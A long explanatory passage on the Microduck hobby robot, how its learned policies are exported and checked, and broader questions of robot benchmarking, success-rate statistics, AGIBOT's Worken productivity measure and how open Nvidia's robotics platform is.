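However, no step in the Pollen and Seeed Studio guides requires an agent or an RTX Spark. Seeed Studio trained its example on a 16 GB Jetson, a small Nvidia computer for robots. An RTX 5090 has 21,760 cores, so if speed depended only on the number of similar cores, the two-hour walking run would take about seven hours on an RTX Spark. That is slow but usable, since the run can be left overnight. The guides do not show what agents contributed to the somersaults in Berlin, so they are not evidence that an agent invented them.

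### From the file to the real duck

Once the simulated duck can roll, the developer exports the policy as an ONNX file. Pollen's export program includes the normaliser, which rescales the sensor readings as it did during training. Without it, the network would receive numbers on the wrong scale, and the duck could move wildly even though the training had worked.

The finished policy runs on the duck's own small Rockchip processor, with 1 GB of memory. It calculates a new action 50 times a second, so it has 20 milliseconds for each. This is easy because the network is tiny. The nine policy files total about 6 MB, or roughly 0.7 MB each. At four bytes per weight, that is about 170,000 weights per file, compared with 3 billion in GR00T 1.7. GR00T's weights alone would take up six times the duck's memory.

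Before using a policy, the Microduck's software checks that it takes 61 numbers and returns 14. An older kind of policy takes 51, so the software rejects it with a clear message while the robot holds its pose. The check prevents one common mistake, but a policy with the right number of outputs in the wrong order would still pass.

Limits on joint movement are another safeguard. A skill by the Hugging Face user q2p makes the duck throw an object from its beak. In all 50 trials, the skill's network commanded a joint position beyond the strict limit, by a median of 0.751 radians (about 43 degrees). The duck's software has to cut these commands back to positions the joints can reach, and q2p advises keeping the beak empty on the first real attempt.

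Owners will be able to install each other's skills with one command and run them with another. One such skill, neil-jo's *polite-bow*, is a four-second bow that returns the duck to a standing position. The upload records which version of the training code produced it, but neil-jo had also made changes that weren't saved to the project's history, and anyone repeating the training exactly would need those too.

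It is harder to judge whether the skills work as well on real Microducks. Pollen's video shows the same behaviour in simulation and on the robot, which is good evidence that it can transfer, but the launch post gives no success rates. Apparently two of four ducks managed the somersault on stage, which is far too few attempts to estimate reliability.

Most of the community's results come from simulation alone. *microduck rough walk e*, a walking policy on Hugging Face trained for uneven ground, fell in 14 of 110 simulated trials, compared with 32 of 110 for the official walk. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But its developer had never run the policy on hardware, and it still falls walking down steps of 2 cm or more. The first few thousand owners could test policies like this one on real floors, which would be a much better study of the sim-to-real gap than any single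 company's video.

### What carries over to a humanoid

Pollen made the Microduck small so that failed experiments would be cheap. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told Axios that the team designed it to be "made to move, ready to fall" (*Hugging Face debuts "Microduck," a $399 robot*, 2026). The figures below compare it with the Agile ONE SN, using the same rough calculations as for the humanoids' falls and balance.

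| | Microduck | Agile ONE SN |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 25 cm | 1.4 m |
| Weight | Under 0.8 kg | 40 or 43 kg |
| Energy released in a fall | About 1 joule | About 270 joules |
| Time for a small lean to grow 2.7 times | 0.11 seconds | 0.27 seconds |
| Motors or degrees of freedom | 15 | 71 |
| Load it can lift | About 0.1 kg | 3 kg |

A one-joule fall is like dropping an apple from a metre up. A student can let the duck fall on a desk a hundred times in an afternoon, without a gantry, and it can often get up without help. A class could buy ten for $3,990 and have ten groups repeat the same experiment. If a method works on only three of the ten ducks, the class learns that it isn't reliable from one robot to the next, which a laboratory with one expensive humanoid might not discover for months.

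The general method is much the same for a Microduck as for a humanoid: writing a reward, finding the loophole in it, varying the simulated physics and comparing the simulator with the robot. A student who has done this with a Microduck will be more useful in a humanoid laboratory.

The Microduck's policies and motor settings do not carry over to the Agile humanoid. The humanoid is about 50 times as heavy and 5.6 times as tall, so a joint in a similar posture needs about 280 times the torque. Its strongest joints deliver 140 newton-metres, and the equivalent on the duck would be only 0.5. Large motors and gearboxes also heat up and bend in ways that engineers can't learn about from a toy-sized servo. Timing is easier on the humanoid, because a taller robot tips over more slowly.

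The Microduck is even less useful for studying how robots use their hands. Its beak can grip a sock, but it cannot turn a screwdriver or feel a plug catch on the edge of a socket. Its published movement policies also do not learn from images or written instructions, so a successful somersault is not evidence that GR00T can put a part in a box. An owner doesn't need a safety system to prevent a falling duck from injuring someone, but a laboratory with a 40 kg humanoid must solve that problem before its first experiment.

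### Orders, deliveries and "the most sold robot"

Pre-orders passed 20,000 after the video from Berlin spread online, ETNews reported on 26 October, citing TechCrunch. The keynote was not the only reason for the demand, since Colinmaire (2026), in *Microduck*, was already describing the robot as a huge success a week after its launch. At the introductory price, 20,000 Microducks would bring in about $8 million before taxes, not counting accessories.

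Pollen aims to make the first deliveries in North America, Europe and the UK before Christmas 2026, but that target covers only the first of its 20,000 customers. It is unclear whether any of them had received a Microduck by early December. Pollen has delivered more than 10,000 Reachy Minis since launching that robot in 2025, so it has experience of production on this scale, but it already has twice as many orders for the Microduck. One ordered now may not arrive in time for a January course, so it would be sensible to have another plan.

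Delangue's suggestion that the Microduck may be the most sold robot of 2026 is, taken literally, wrong by a wide margin. Companies sell millions of robot vacuum cleaners a year, and factories install roughly half a million industrial robots. Even if Pollen delivered all 20,000 ducks in 2026, that would be only about 4 per cent of the number of industrial robots installed in a year.

A narrower version could be true. Twenty thousand is ten times the number of research humanoids Agile Robots hopes to build in 2027, and the Microduck may well outsell every other two-legged robot that owners can train themselves. Testing that would require delivery figures from Pollen and large humanoid makers such as Unitree. Pre-orders are not enough, because customers can cancel them and many of the robots may arrive in 2027.

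### Nvidia's reported purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia reportedly plans to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, which would mean it also owned Pollen. Popa mentioned the purchase on 31 August, seven weeks before the keynote. Reuters' account of the keynote does not mention it and still describes Pollen as a French start-up working with Hugging Face. The purchase is therefore best treated as reported but not completed until either company announces that it has closed. A deal of this size would normally need approval from competition authorities, which can take many months.

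If the report is right, Huang was giving free publicity to a company he was trying to buy. That is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but it probably isn't the only reason the ducks appeared. A friendly robot is a better way to end a two-hour talk than a data centre, and Nvidia had already shown Reachy Mini in its January keynote at the CES trade show, as Hugging Face's *NVIDIA brings agents to life with DGX Spark and Reachy Mini* (2026) describes.

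The Microduck is also a negligible part of what Nvidia would be buying, since its $8 million in orders is less than 0.1% of the reported price. The site where developers share models and datasets is far more important. Nvidia distributes GR00T and Human 1M there, and its competitors publish their robot models there too. Those competitors would want to know whether Nvidia would keep treating their work the same as its own.

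## Testing the robot and judging the platform

Many published success rates for robots come from 10 or 20 attempts, run by the people who built the machine or trained the policy. These tests are enough to show that a method can work, but a customer also needs to know how often it will fail.

### How to run a fair test

For the task of putting a metal part in a cardboard box, a team could test a policy like this:

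1. Write down what counts as success before the first attempt. For example, the part must be in the box within 30 seconds, with the robot's hand empty and the box undamaged.
2. Choose the positions of the part and the box at random, and include some parts and boxes that are new to the policy.
3. When comparing two policies, alternate between them, so that a change in the light or a hot motor affects both. The person scoring the attempts should not know which policy is running.
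4. Count the attempt as a failure if anyone touches the robot, the part or the box, or takes over the controls.
5. Time every attempt, and note drops, collisions and wrong grasps even when the robot succeeds in the end.
6. Run the robot for at least one full shift and record the time between failures.
7. Keep a video of every attempt.

Human help can inflate a robot's success rate. If the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, or 90 per cent, but somebody straightened the box during 5 of those successes, it succeeded alone only 13 times, or 65 per cent.

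A plain success count also leaves out mistakes that would matter in a shop's warehouse, such as sending an item to the wrong customer. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that completed its task after dropping a milk jug outside the bin and putting an orange in the bin by mistake.

Their experiments also suggest which conditions to vary in a test. They tested π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, on two easy tasks with a banana, a cube and a bowl. It succeeded 95 per cent of the time when the objects' starting positions varied by up to 20 cm, but only 62.5 per cent of the time when they varied by up to 30 cm. Moving the wrist camera cut success to 60 per cent, so a team should check the camera's mounting before every test.

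Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the models coped well with changes in lighting holds for π0.5, but the older and weaker π0 never succeeded with strong shadows or overexposed images. Vague instructions cut π0.5's success rate from 28 to 15.3 per cent across the full set of 120 tasks.

### What 18 successes in 20 attempts prove

Suppose the robot puts the part in the box in 18 of 20 attempts. The observed success rate *p̂* is 90 per cent, but a policy with a somewhat higher or lower true rate could easily produce the same result. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

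[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p̂* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, the result is 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70 to 97 per cent.

An interval this wide makes it hard to compare policies. If a second policy succeeded only 14 times in 20, it could still be as good as the first, because two equally good policies would show a gap at least that large about 24 per cent of the time.

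For a factory that repeats the task 1,000 times a day, the interval corresponds to between 28 and 301 failures a day. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts would leave a lower limit of 84 per cent on the success rate, or about 160 failures a day.

If the factory can accept one failure a day, it needs a success rate of 99.9 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the robot would have to complete about 3,000 attempts in a row without failing, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If it failed once, it would need about 4,700 attempts in total. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, so 3,000 attempts with the same box under the same lamp would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

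A robot that notices its own failures can try again and succeed much more often. If each try had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, a robot allowed three tries would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. But a part lying at an awkward angle may make all three tries fail, so the team has to measure the success rate with retries instead of calculating it.

Some jobs allow even fewer failures. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) covers cable work in data centres, where operators want their systems available more than 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows less than 53 minutes of downtime a year. If a robot knocked out a neighbouring cable while swapping another, and each repair took ten minutes, six such accidents in a year would exceed that limit.

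Measuring the average time between failures also takes a long test. Four failures in an eight-hour shift give an average of two hours, but the true average could plausibly be between 0.8 and 7.3 hours.

### The open benchmarks

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of attempts. At the November robot learning conference, Nvidia introduced what Docca calls "new open benchmarks", built with partners. Nvidia's framework for this work is Isaac Lab-Arena, which it describes as open source. Developers use it to put together a robot, a scene and a task from reusable parts, then test a policy in many simulated copies of that setup at once.

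NVIDIA names these benchmarks, among others, in Arena's release notes:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Status in the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwheel RoboFinals | Industrial tasks in detailed simulation | Listed as part of Arena |
| Lightwheel RoboCasa Tasks | More than 138 tasks, with at least seven robots | Listed as part of Arena |
| RoboLab | Following instructions to pick up and place household objects | Coming soon |
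| DexBench | Fine handling with robot hands | Coming soon |
| NIST Board 1 | Fitting pegs, gears, connectors and threaded parts on a standard board | Coming soon |
| GR00T Industrial Benchmarks | Industrial tasks | Coming soon |

A team should check which of the last four it can now run in Arena. RoboLab already works on its own.

DexBench is the most relevant to the reference humanoids because it concerns hands. RLWRLD (2026), a South Korean robot AI company, announced the project in June as a collaboration with Nvidia to develop industry standards. In November, Nvidia said it planned to invest in RLWRLD, according to The Robot Report. An industry standard would be more credible if companies with no financial link to Nvidia also helped write it.

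RoboLab is the best documented. Its 120 tasks test whether a policy can recognise objects, understand relations such as "outside the plate" and carry out procedures such as stacking. A task's difficulty score is its number of subtasks plus up to 3 points for its hardest skill, and a score of 5 or more counts as complex. A task with three subtasks that includes turning an object over would score 6.

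Policies get partial credit for unfinished tasks. On complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 13.5 per cent of the time, but its average score was 0.44 out of 1. The partial score helps developers find the stage where a policy goes wrong, but customers will care more about the success rate because they need the whole task done.

Nvidia makes both RoboLab and some of the models that compete on it, which is a conflict of interest. The early results are reassuring, though. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, reported an overall success rate of 7.2 per cent for Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6, about a quarter of π0.5's. They also tested only policies trained on recordings from real robots, which makes it harder to score well by learning the simulator's quirks.

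NVIDIA's leaderboard gives the number of successes as well as the percentages, so readers can calculate the uncertainty. For example, GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 42 of 420 attempts at relational tasks, which gives an uncertainty interval of 7.5 to 13.2 per cent. Results for individual tasks are much less certain because with ten attempts at each, the margin can be about 30 percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 attempts for comparing policies on a single task.

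*DexArena* (2026) is a useful alternative for laboratories choosing a humanoid. It has 10 long tasks, divided into 30 stages, and runs on SAPIEN, a simulator not made by Nvidia. It supports hands from Wuji and Sharpa, the suppliers for the two reference humanoids. A laboratory could therefore compare the two makes of hand on the same simulated objects before buying either, but it would first need to check that the simulated hands match the ones on sale.

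### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Researchers usually check a simulated benchmark against RoboArena, in which people at several institutions compare policies on real robots. RoboArena turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess. A policy rated *d* points above another should win a comparison with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A policy with a 100-point lead therefore wins about 64 per cent of the time, but the lead does not measure how often either policy completes the task.

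RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena. Four policies can appear in 24 orders, so a match by chance would happen about 4 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but GR00T N1.6 was not among the four because it had no RoboArena rating. NVIDIA's statement that policies rank on RoboLab "as they do in the real world" is too strong for a leaderboard with more than 20 entries.

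*RoboWorld* (2026) provides better evidence. It repeated RoboArena's tests inside a world model, with the same eight policies and starting conditions, and used GPT-4o to score the results. The correlation with the real ratings was 0.989, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it improved with more trials. The comparison took 100 hours on an H100, far less effort than resetting real tables and objects. Other projects have checked much less. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), for example, compared simulation with reality on one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies.

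A high correlation between simulated and real results shows that a simulator can identify the better policy, but its success rates may still be wrong. If three policies scored 90, 80 and 70 per cent in simulation but 45, 40 and 35 per cent in reality, the correlation would be perfect. A factory that relied on the simulated figures would expect the best policy to fail 10 per cent of the time, when it would actually fail 55 per cent of the time.

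These checks also cover a narrow range of work. Yang and colleagues tested only a single Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, although NVIDIA designed the tasks to work with any robot. They acknowledge that RoboLab does not fully cover cables, cloth or bags and includes few tasks that need precise force. A good RoboLab score is therefore weak evidence that a humanoid can plug in a cable.

Nvidia wants to explore using Cosmos to generate simulated tests. Because GR00T 2 is built on Cosmos, the policy and the test could contain the same error about how a part slips, and the robot would pass in simulation but drop the part in the factory. Tests of GR00T 2 should also use a different simulator.

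Physical tests remain necessary, and a new project could make them easier to get. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a partnership with Hugging Face that offers more than 100 robots in 140 environments. The partners plan to provide 10,000 hours of testing and publish every attempt, including failures. If each attempt and reset took two minutes, that would allow 300,000 attempts, enough to test 20 policies about 107 times each in every environment. This is just over the number Yang and colleagues recommend. O'Shei thinks recordings of failures will be more valuable than the leaderboard because developers can use them to teach robots how to recover.

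### Worken, a measure of productive work

A policy can pass a benchmark and still do little useful work if the robot spends half the day charging or waiting for help. On 29 October 2026, the Chinese humanoid maker AGIBOT proposed a unit called the Worken to measure what robots actually produce. 温 (2026), in *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*, gives the formula that co-founder Peng Zhihui presented on stage:

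Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output compared with a person's

Suppose ten robots each work seven hours without help and pack 120 parts an hour, while a person packs 200. Each robot's relative output is 0.6, so together they produce 10 × 7 × 0.6 = 42 Worken, equivalent to 42 hours of human work.

This is a better measure than the number of robots sold, because a robot in storage scores zero. AGIBOT says it has made 20,000 robots, and Peng acknowledges that production is not the same as productivity. But the score depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were a slower worker who packs 150 parts an hour, the same robots would produce 56 Worken. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, expects this comparison to be contentious, because people adapt to unusual packaging while a robot's efficiency depends on how narrowly the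 maker defines the job. O'Shei also warns that a robot's total running time can hide frequent human help, resets and pauses for overheating.

The formula also omits the people who look after the robots, so a customer should ask for the gain net of their hours. AGIBOT has one member of staff for every three robots in its large deployments and wants one for every ten by the end of 2026, according to *给机器人算“绩效”* (胡, 2026). In the packing example, one person for every three robots would mean about 23 hours of human work, reducing the net gain from 42 hours to 19. At one for every ten, the net gain would be 35 hours.

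AGIBOT's largest published total is 33,480 Worken, or about 112 per robot, from 300 robots that entertain visitors at a theme park in Zhuhai. 胡 does not report what period the total covers or how AGIBOT compared a performing robot with a person. AGIBOT calculates the figures internally and has applied to register "Worken" as a trademark. Its executives have suggested charging customers by the Worken one day, which would make independent measurement essential.

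### What Nvidia's partners actually use

European robot makers were prominent in the Berlin announcement, but they use different parts of Nvidia's platform for very different purposes. The table combines the accounts of Rojas and 杨.

| Company | What it uses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ABB Robotics | Omniverse, Nvidia's software for building virtual factories, with ABB's own RobotStudio HyperReality | Testing robot installations virtually before building them |
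| KUKA | Omniverse | Simulating factories and setting up equipment virtually |
| Sereact | GR00T and Cosmos Transfer | Training its Cortex software to handle goods with Universal Robots arms |
| Bear Robotics | GR00T, Jetson Thor and Isaac OS | Warehouse work, returns and industrial jobs |
| Hexagon Robotics | Jetson Thor and Isaac OS | Helping robots map their surroundings and find their position |
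| NEURA Robotics | Nvidia's platform, with no component specified | Developing autonomous robots |
| Humanoid | Nvidia's platform, with no component specified | Developing autonomous robots |

Neither Rojas nor 杨 gives deployment figures for any of these seven companies. Rojas describes several projects as production uses, but does not give the number of robots, hours worked or failure rate. Some companies may have good results that they have not published or that these articles left out, so a buyer should ask for them.

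ABB and KUKA's use of Omniverse doesn't show that humanoids work, because a factory can also save money by discovering in simulation that a conventional, scripted arm will hit a pillar. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Four Robot Makers Are Adopting Its Simulation Tools* (2026) adds FANUC and Yaskawa to the list, but their adoption isn't evidence that humanoids work either. Sereact and Bear Robotics are more relevant because they train GR00T for real jobs, though Sereact's robots are arms.

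The November announcement was similar. Docca reports that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, Nexuni is testing it for handling laundry, and Siemens is evaluating it. Foxconn's project could become important evidence, since server assembly involves many cables and connectors, but Docca gives no results from it.

### Humanoids at work in 2026

The best-documented factory use of a humanoid in 2026 is probably AGIBOT's deployment at Longcheer Technology, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. AGIBOT's G2 robots load tablets into test equipment on a production line in Nanchang, remove them and sort them by whether they passed. The G2 has wheels, so it avoids much of the balance problem that the two reference humanoids face.

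The performance figures come from AGIBOT. Particle.news' *AGIBOT Sets 2026 'Deployment Year One' After Robots Go Live* reports up to 310 tablets an hour and a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds. One robot handling one tablet per cycle would process only 180 to 189 an hour, so the 310 figure must cover at least two robots or more than one tablet per cycle. A customer would need to know which to work out the cost per tablet.

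In a spring release, AGIBOT said several robots were already working and it planned to have 100 by the third quarter. 胡 lists the Longcheer line among the sites where AGIBOT measures Worken, but does not give the line's total or its number of robots. None of these accounts includes total working hours, a failure rate or Longcheer's own assessment. At 20 seconds per cycle, one robot would complete 3,000 cycles in less than 17 hours, so AGIBOT and Longcheer should be able to publish strong evidence of reliability.

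Agility Robotics' Digit is a closer test of Nvidia's tools, because Agility trains it in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) names the logistics company GXO and the parts manufacturer Schaeffler as customers that have deployed Digit. This is good evidence that a humanoid trained with Nvidia's simulator can reach a commercial site. But the case study does not report operating hours or failures, and it is about whole-body control, so it is not evidence about GR00T.

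Figure gave more detail about a 2025 deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, and that the forearm was a leading source of hardware failures. These are also the maker's figures, but other companies should publish at least as much.

### How open is the platform?

Nvidia calls Isaac an open platform, but the terms differ by part. The table shows what a company can do with each part and how much that part depends on Nvidia's chips.

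| Part | Terms | Use without Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 1.7 | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | Probably possible, with extra engineering |
| GR00T 2 | No licence stated by mid-November | Not yet clear |
| Isaac Lab | Open source | Fast training needs an Nvidia graphics processor |
| RoboLab | CC BY-NC 4.0, for non-commercial use | No |
| Isaac ROS | Open-source packages | The accelerated packages need Nvidia's processors, but ROS itself does not |
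| A small policy exported as an ONNX file | Depends on the model and data | Yes |

The code page for *RoboLab* (2026) specifies a non-commercial licence and an Nvidia RTX graphics card, preferably with at least 48 GB of memory. A university can use the benchmark in its research, but a robot maker should get permission before testing a product with it. The licence makes RoboLab a poor choice for an industry standard because it most restricts the companies whose robots most need testing.

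Ai2 has been more open with its robot model MolmoAct 2, releasing the training code, every training dataset and the recordings of its evaluations. Outsiders can therefore check whether a test object also appeared in the training data. They can't fully do this for Nvidia's GR00T 2, because most of the human video used to train it is not public.

Some of the larger models also need more Nvidia hardware than the robot carries. Nvidia runs the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Nano-Policy on an RTX PRO 6000 card in a workstation beside the robot, and camera images and movements are sent between the two over a network. A laboratory using this model must pay for the workstation and plan what the robot does when the network fails. The 4-billion-parameter Edge version runs on the robot.

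### What leaving Nvidia would cost

A team's recorded demonstrations are usually the easiest thing to move to another platform, provided the team keeps the original images, joint positions and commands. Robot descriptions in URDF also work in many simulators. The team can keep code that uses ordinary ROS, which Washabaugh describes as a project of Open Robotics, an organization independent of Nvidia. It would mainly have to replace Nvidia's accelerated packages, and some tasks might then run more slowly.

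Simulated tasks take more work to move. If a laboratory has 30 tasks in Isaac Lab, and each takes three days to rewrite and retune for another simulator, one engineer would need 90 working days, or more than four months, to move them all. The policies may then need retraining.

Replacing the computer inside a reference humanoid would probably be hardest. The team would need new drivers for the cameras and hands, a version of the model that runs fast enough on the new chip and another round of timing tests. If the robot used Halos, its maker would also have to replace part of the safety system and have the robot assessed again. Most laboratories would do better to keep the humanoid as it is and choose a different computer for the next one.

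A team can reduce these costs from the start by storing recordings in a format that other software reads, keeping its reward formulas separate from simulator code and occasionally running a policy on another maker's hardware. Spending a day each year on the hardware test is much less trouble than discovering the problems after a price rise.

### A common platform or a closed one?

The case for a common platform in research is strong, for much the same reasons as for a standard body. A student who finds an error in a gripper's simulation can also fix it for everyone, and small companies can start with a working model and spend their money on the part of the job they know best, as Sereact does with goods handling.

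The main risk is that one company gains too much control over prices and technical choices. If Nvidia stopped supporting an older Jetson computer, thousands of working robots might need upgrades their owners did not want. Another risk is that many laboratories make the same errors. If most use the same simulator, they may all train policies that depend on the same unrealistic friction, and their matching results would look like confirmation. Rojas sees the industry moving towards fewer, more standardised software platforms, which would make both problems more serious.

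Figure, by contrast, develops its Helix model and its robot together and has not released Helix for other companies to use. When Figure introduced Helix in February 2025, its design was much like that of GR00T N1. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model interpreted the scene seven to nine times a second, and an 80-million-parameter network produced movements 200 times a second.

Figure's engineers can move a camera, change the motor control and retrain Helix without waiting for another supplier, which can produce a better robot. The customer also has only one company to call when the robot stops working. But outsiders cannot post-train Helix for their own machines or run it through RoboLab, so they cannot compare it directly with GR00T.

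A university should choose the open platform, because its researchers need to change the model and publish how it works. A factory can reasonably buy a closed robot if the contract guarantees the number of good parts per hour and limits stoppages and human help. A factory that bought from Figure would still depend partly on Nvidia, because Figure develops its robots with Nvidia's tools.
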